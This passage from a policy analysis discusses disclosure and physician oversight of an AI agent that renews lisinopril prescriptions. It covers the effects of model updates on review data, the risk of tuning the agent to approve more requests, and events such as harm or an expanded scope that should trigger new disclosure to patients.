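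Frequent updates could prevent an agent from ever earning an exemption. Suppose it renews 5,000 lisinopril prescriptions a month and doctors check 10% of them. Collecting 2,700 reviewed cases would take more than five months. If the company replaced the model every three months, some of those cases would always come from an older version. The company could have doctors check more cases, update the model less often, or keep telling patients that an AI is involved.

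Even a small adjustment to the agent can matter, though patients might notice only that the service had become more convenient. In the pilot, the agent referred about 280 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians thought 193 of those referrals were right. Suppose the company tunes the agent to approve the 87 requests it referred unnecessarily, but it also starts approving a tenth of the 193. That would add about 19 inappropriate renewals to the 22 that neither physician accepted before, nearly doubling the total.

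Disclosure should also resume after harm. Utah's agreements with Nolla and Expect Fitness require that a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure be reported within 24 hours, and any of these returns the system to full physician review. It should also restore the notice to patients, including those who have already received medicine from the faulty version and may need to act.

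Doctronic should also make a new disclosure when it widens what its agent may do. It hopes to add drugs that it left out for safety, such as injections for diabetes. A good record with lisinopril would not show that the agent can judge those drugs, and patients used to having it renew their tablets would have no reason to expect the change. Disclosure is also needed if the agent begins to change doses, accept patients with kidney disease or send records to another company, or if physicians start reviewing only a sample of its decisions instead of all of them. Before any of these changes takes effect, the company should tell patients what is different and ask for their consent again if the change falls outside what they agreed to.
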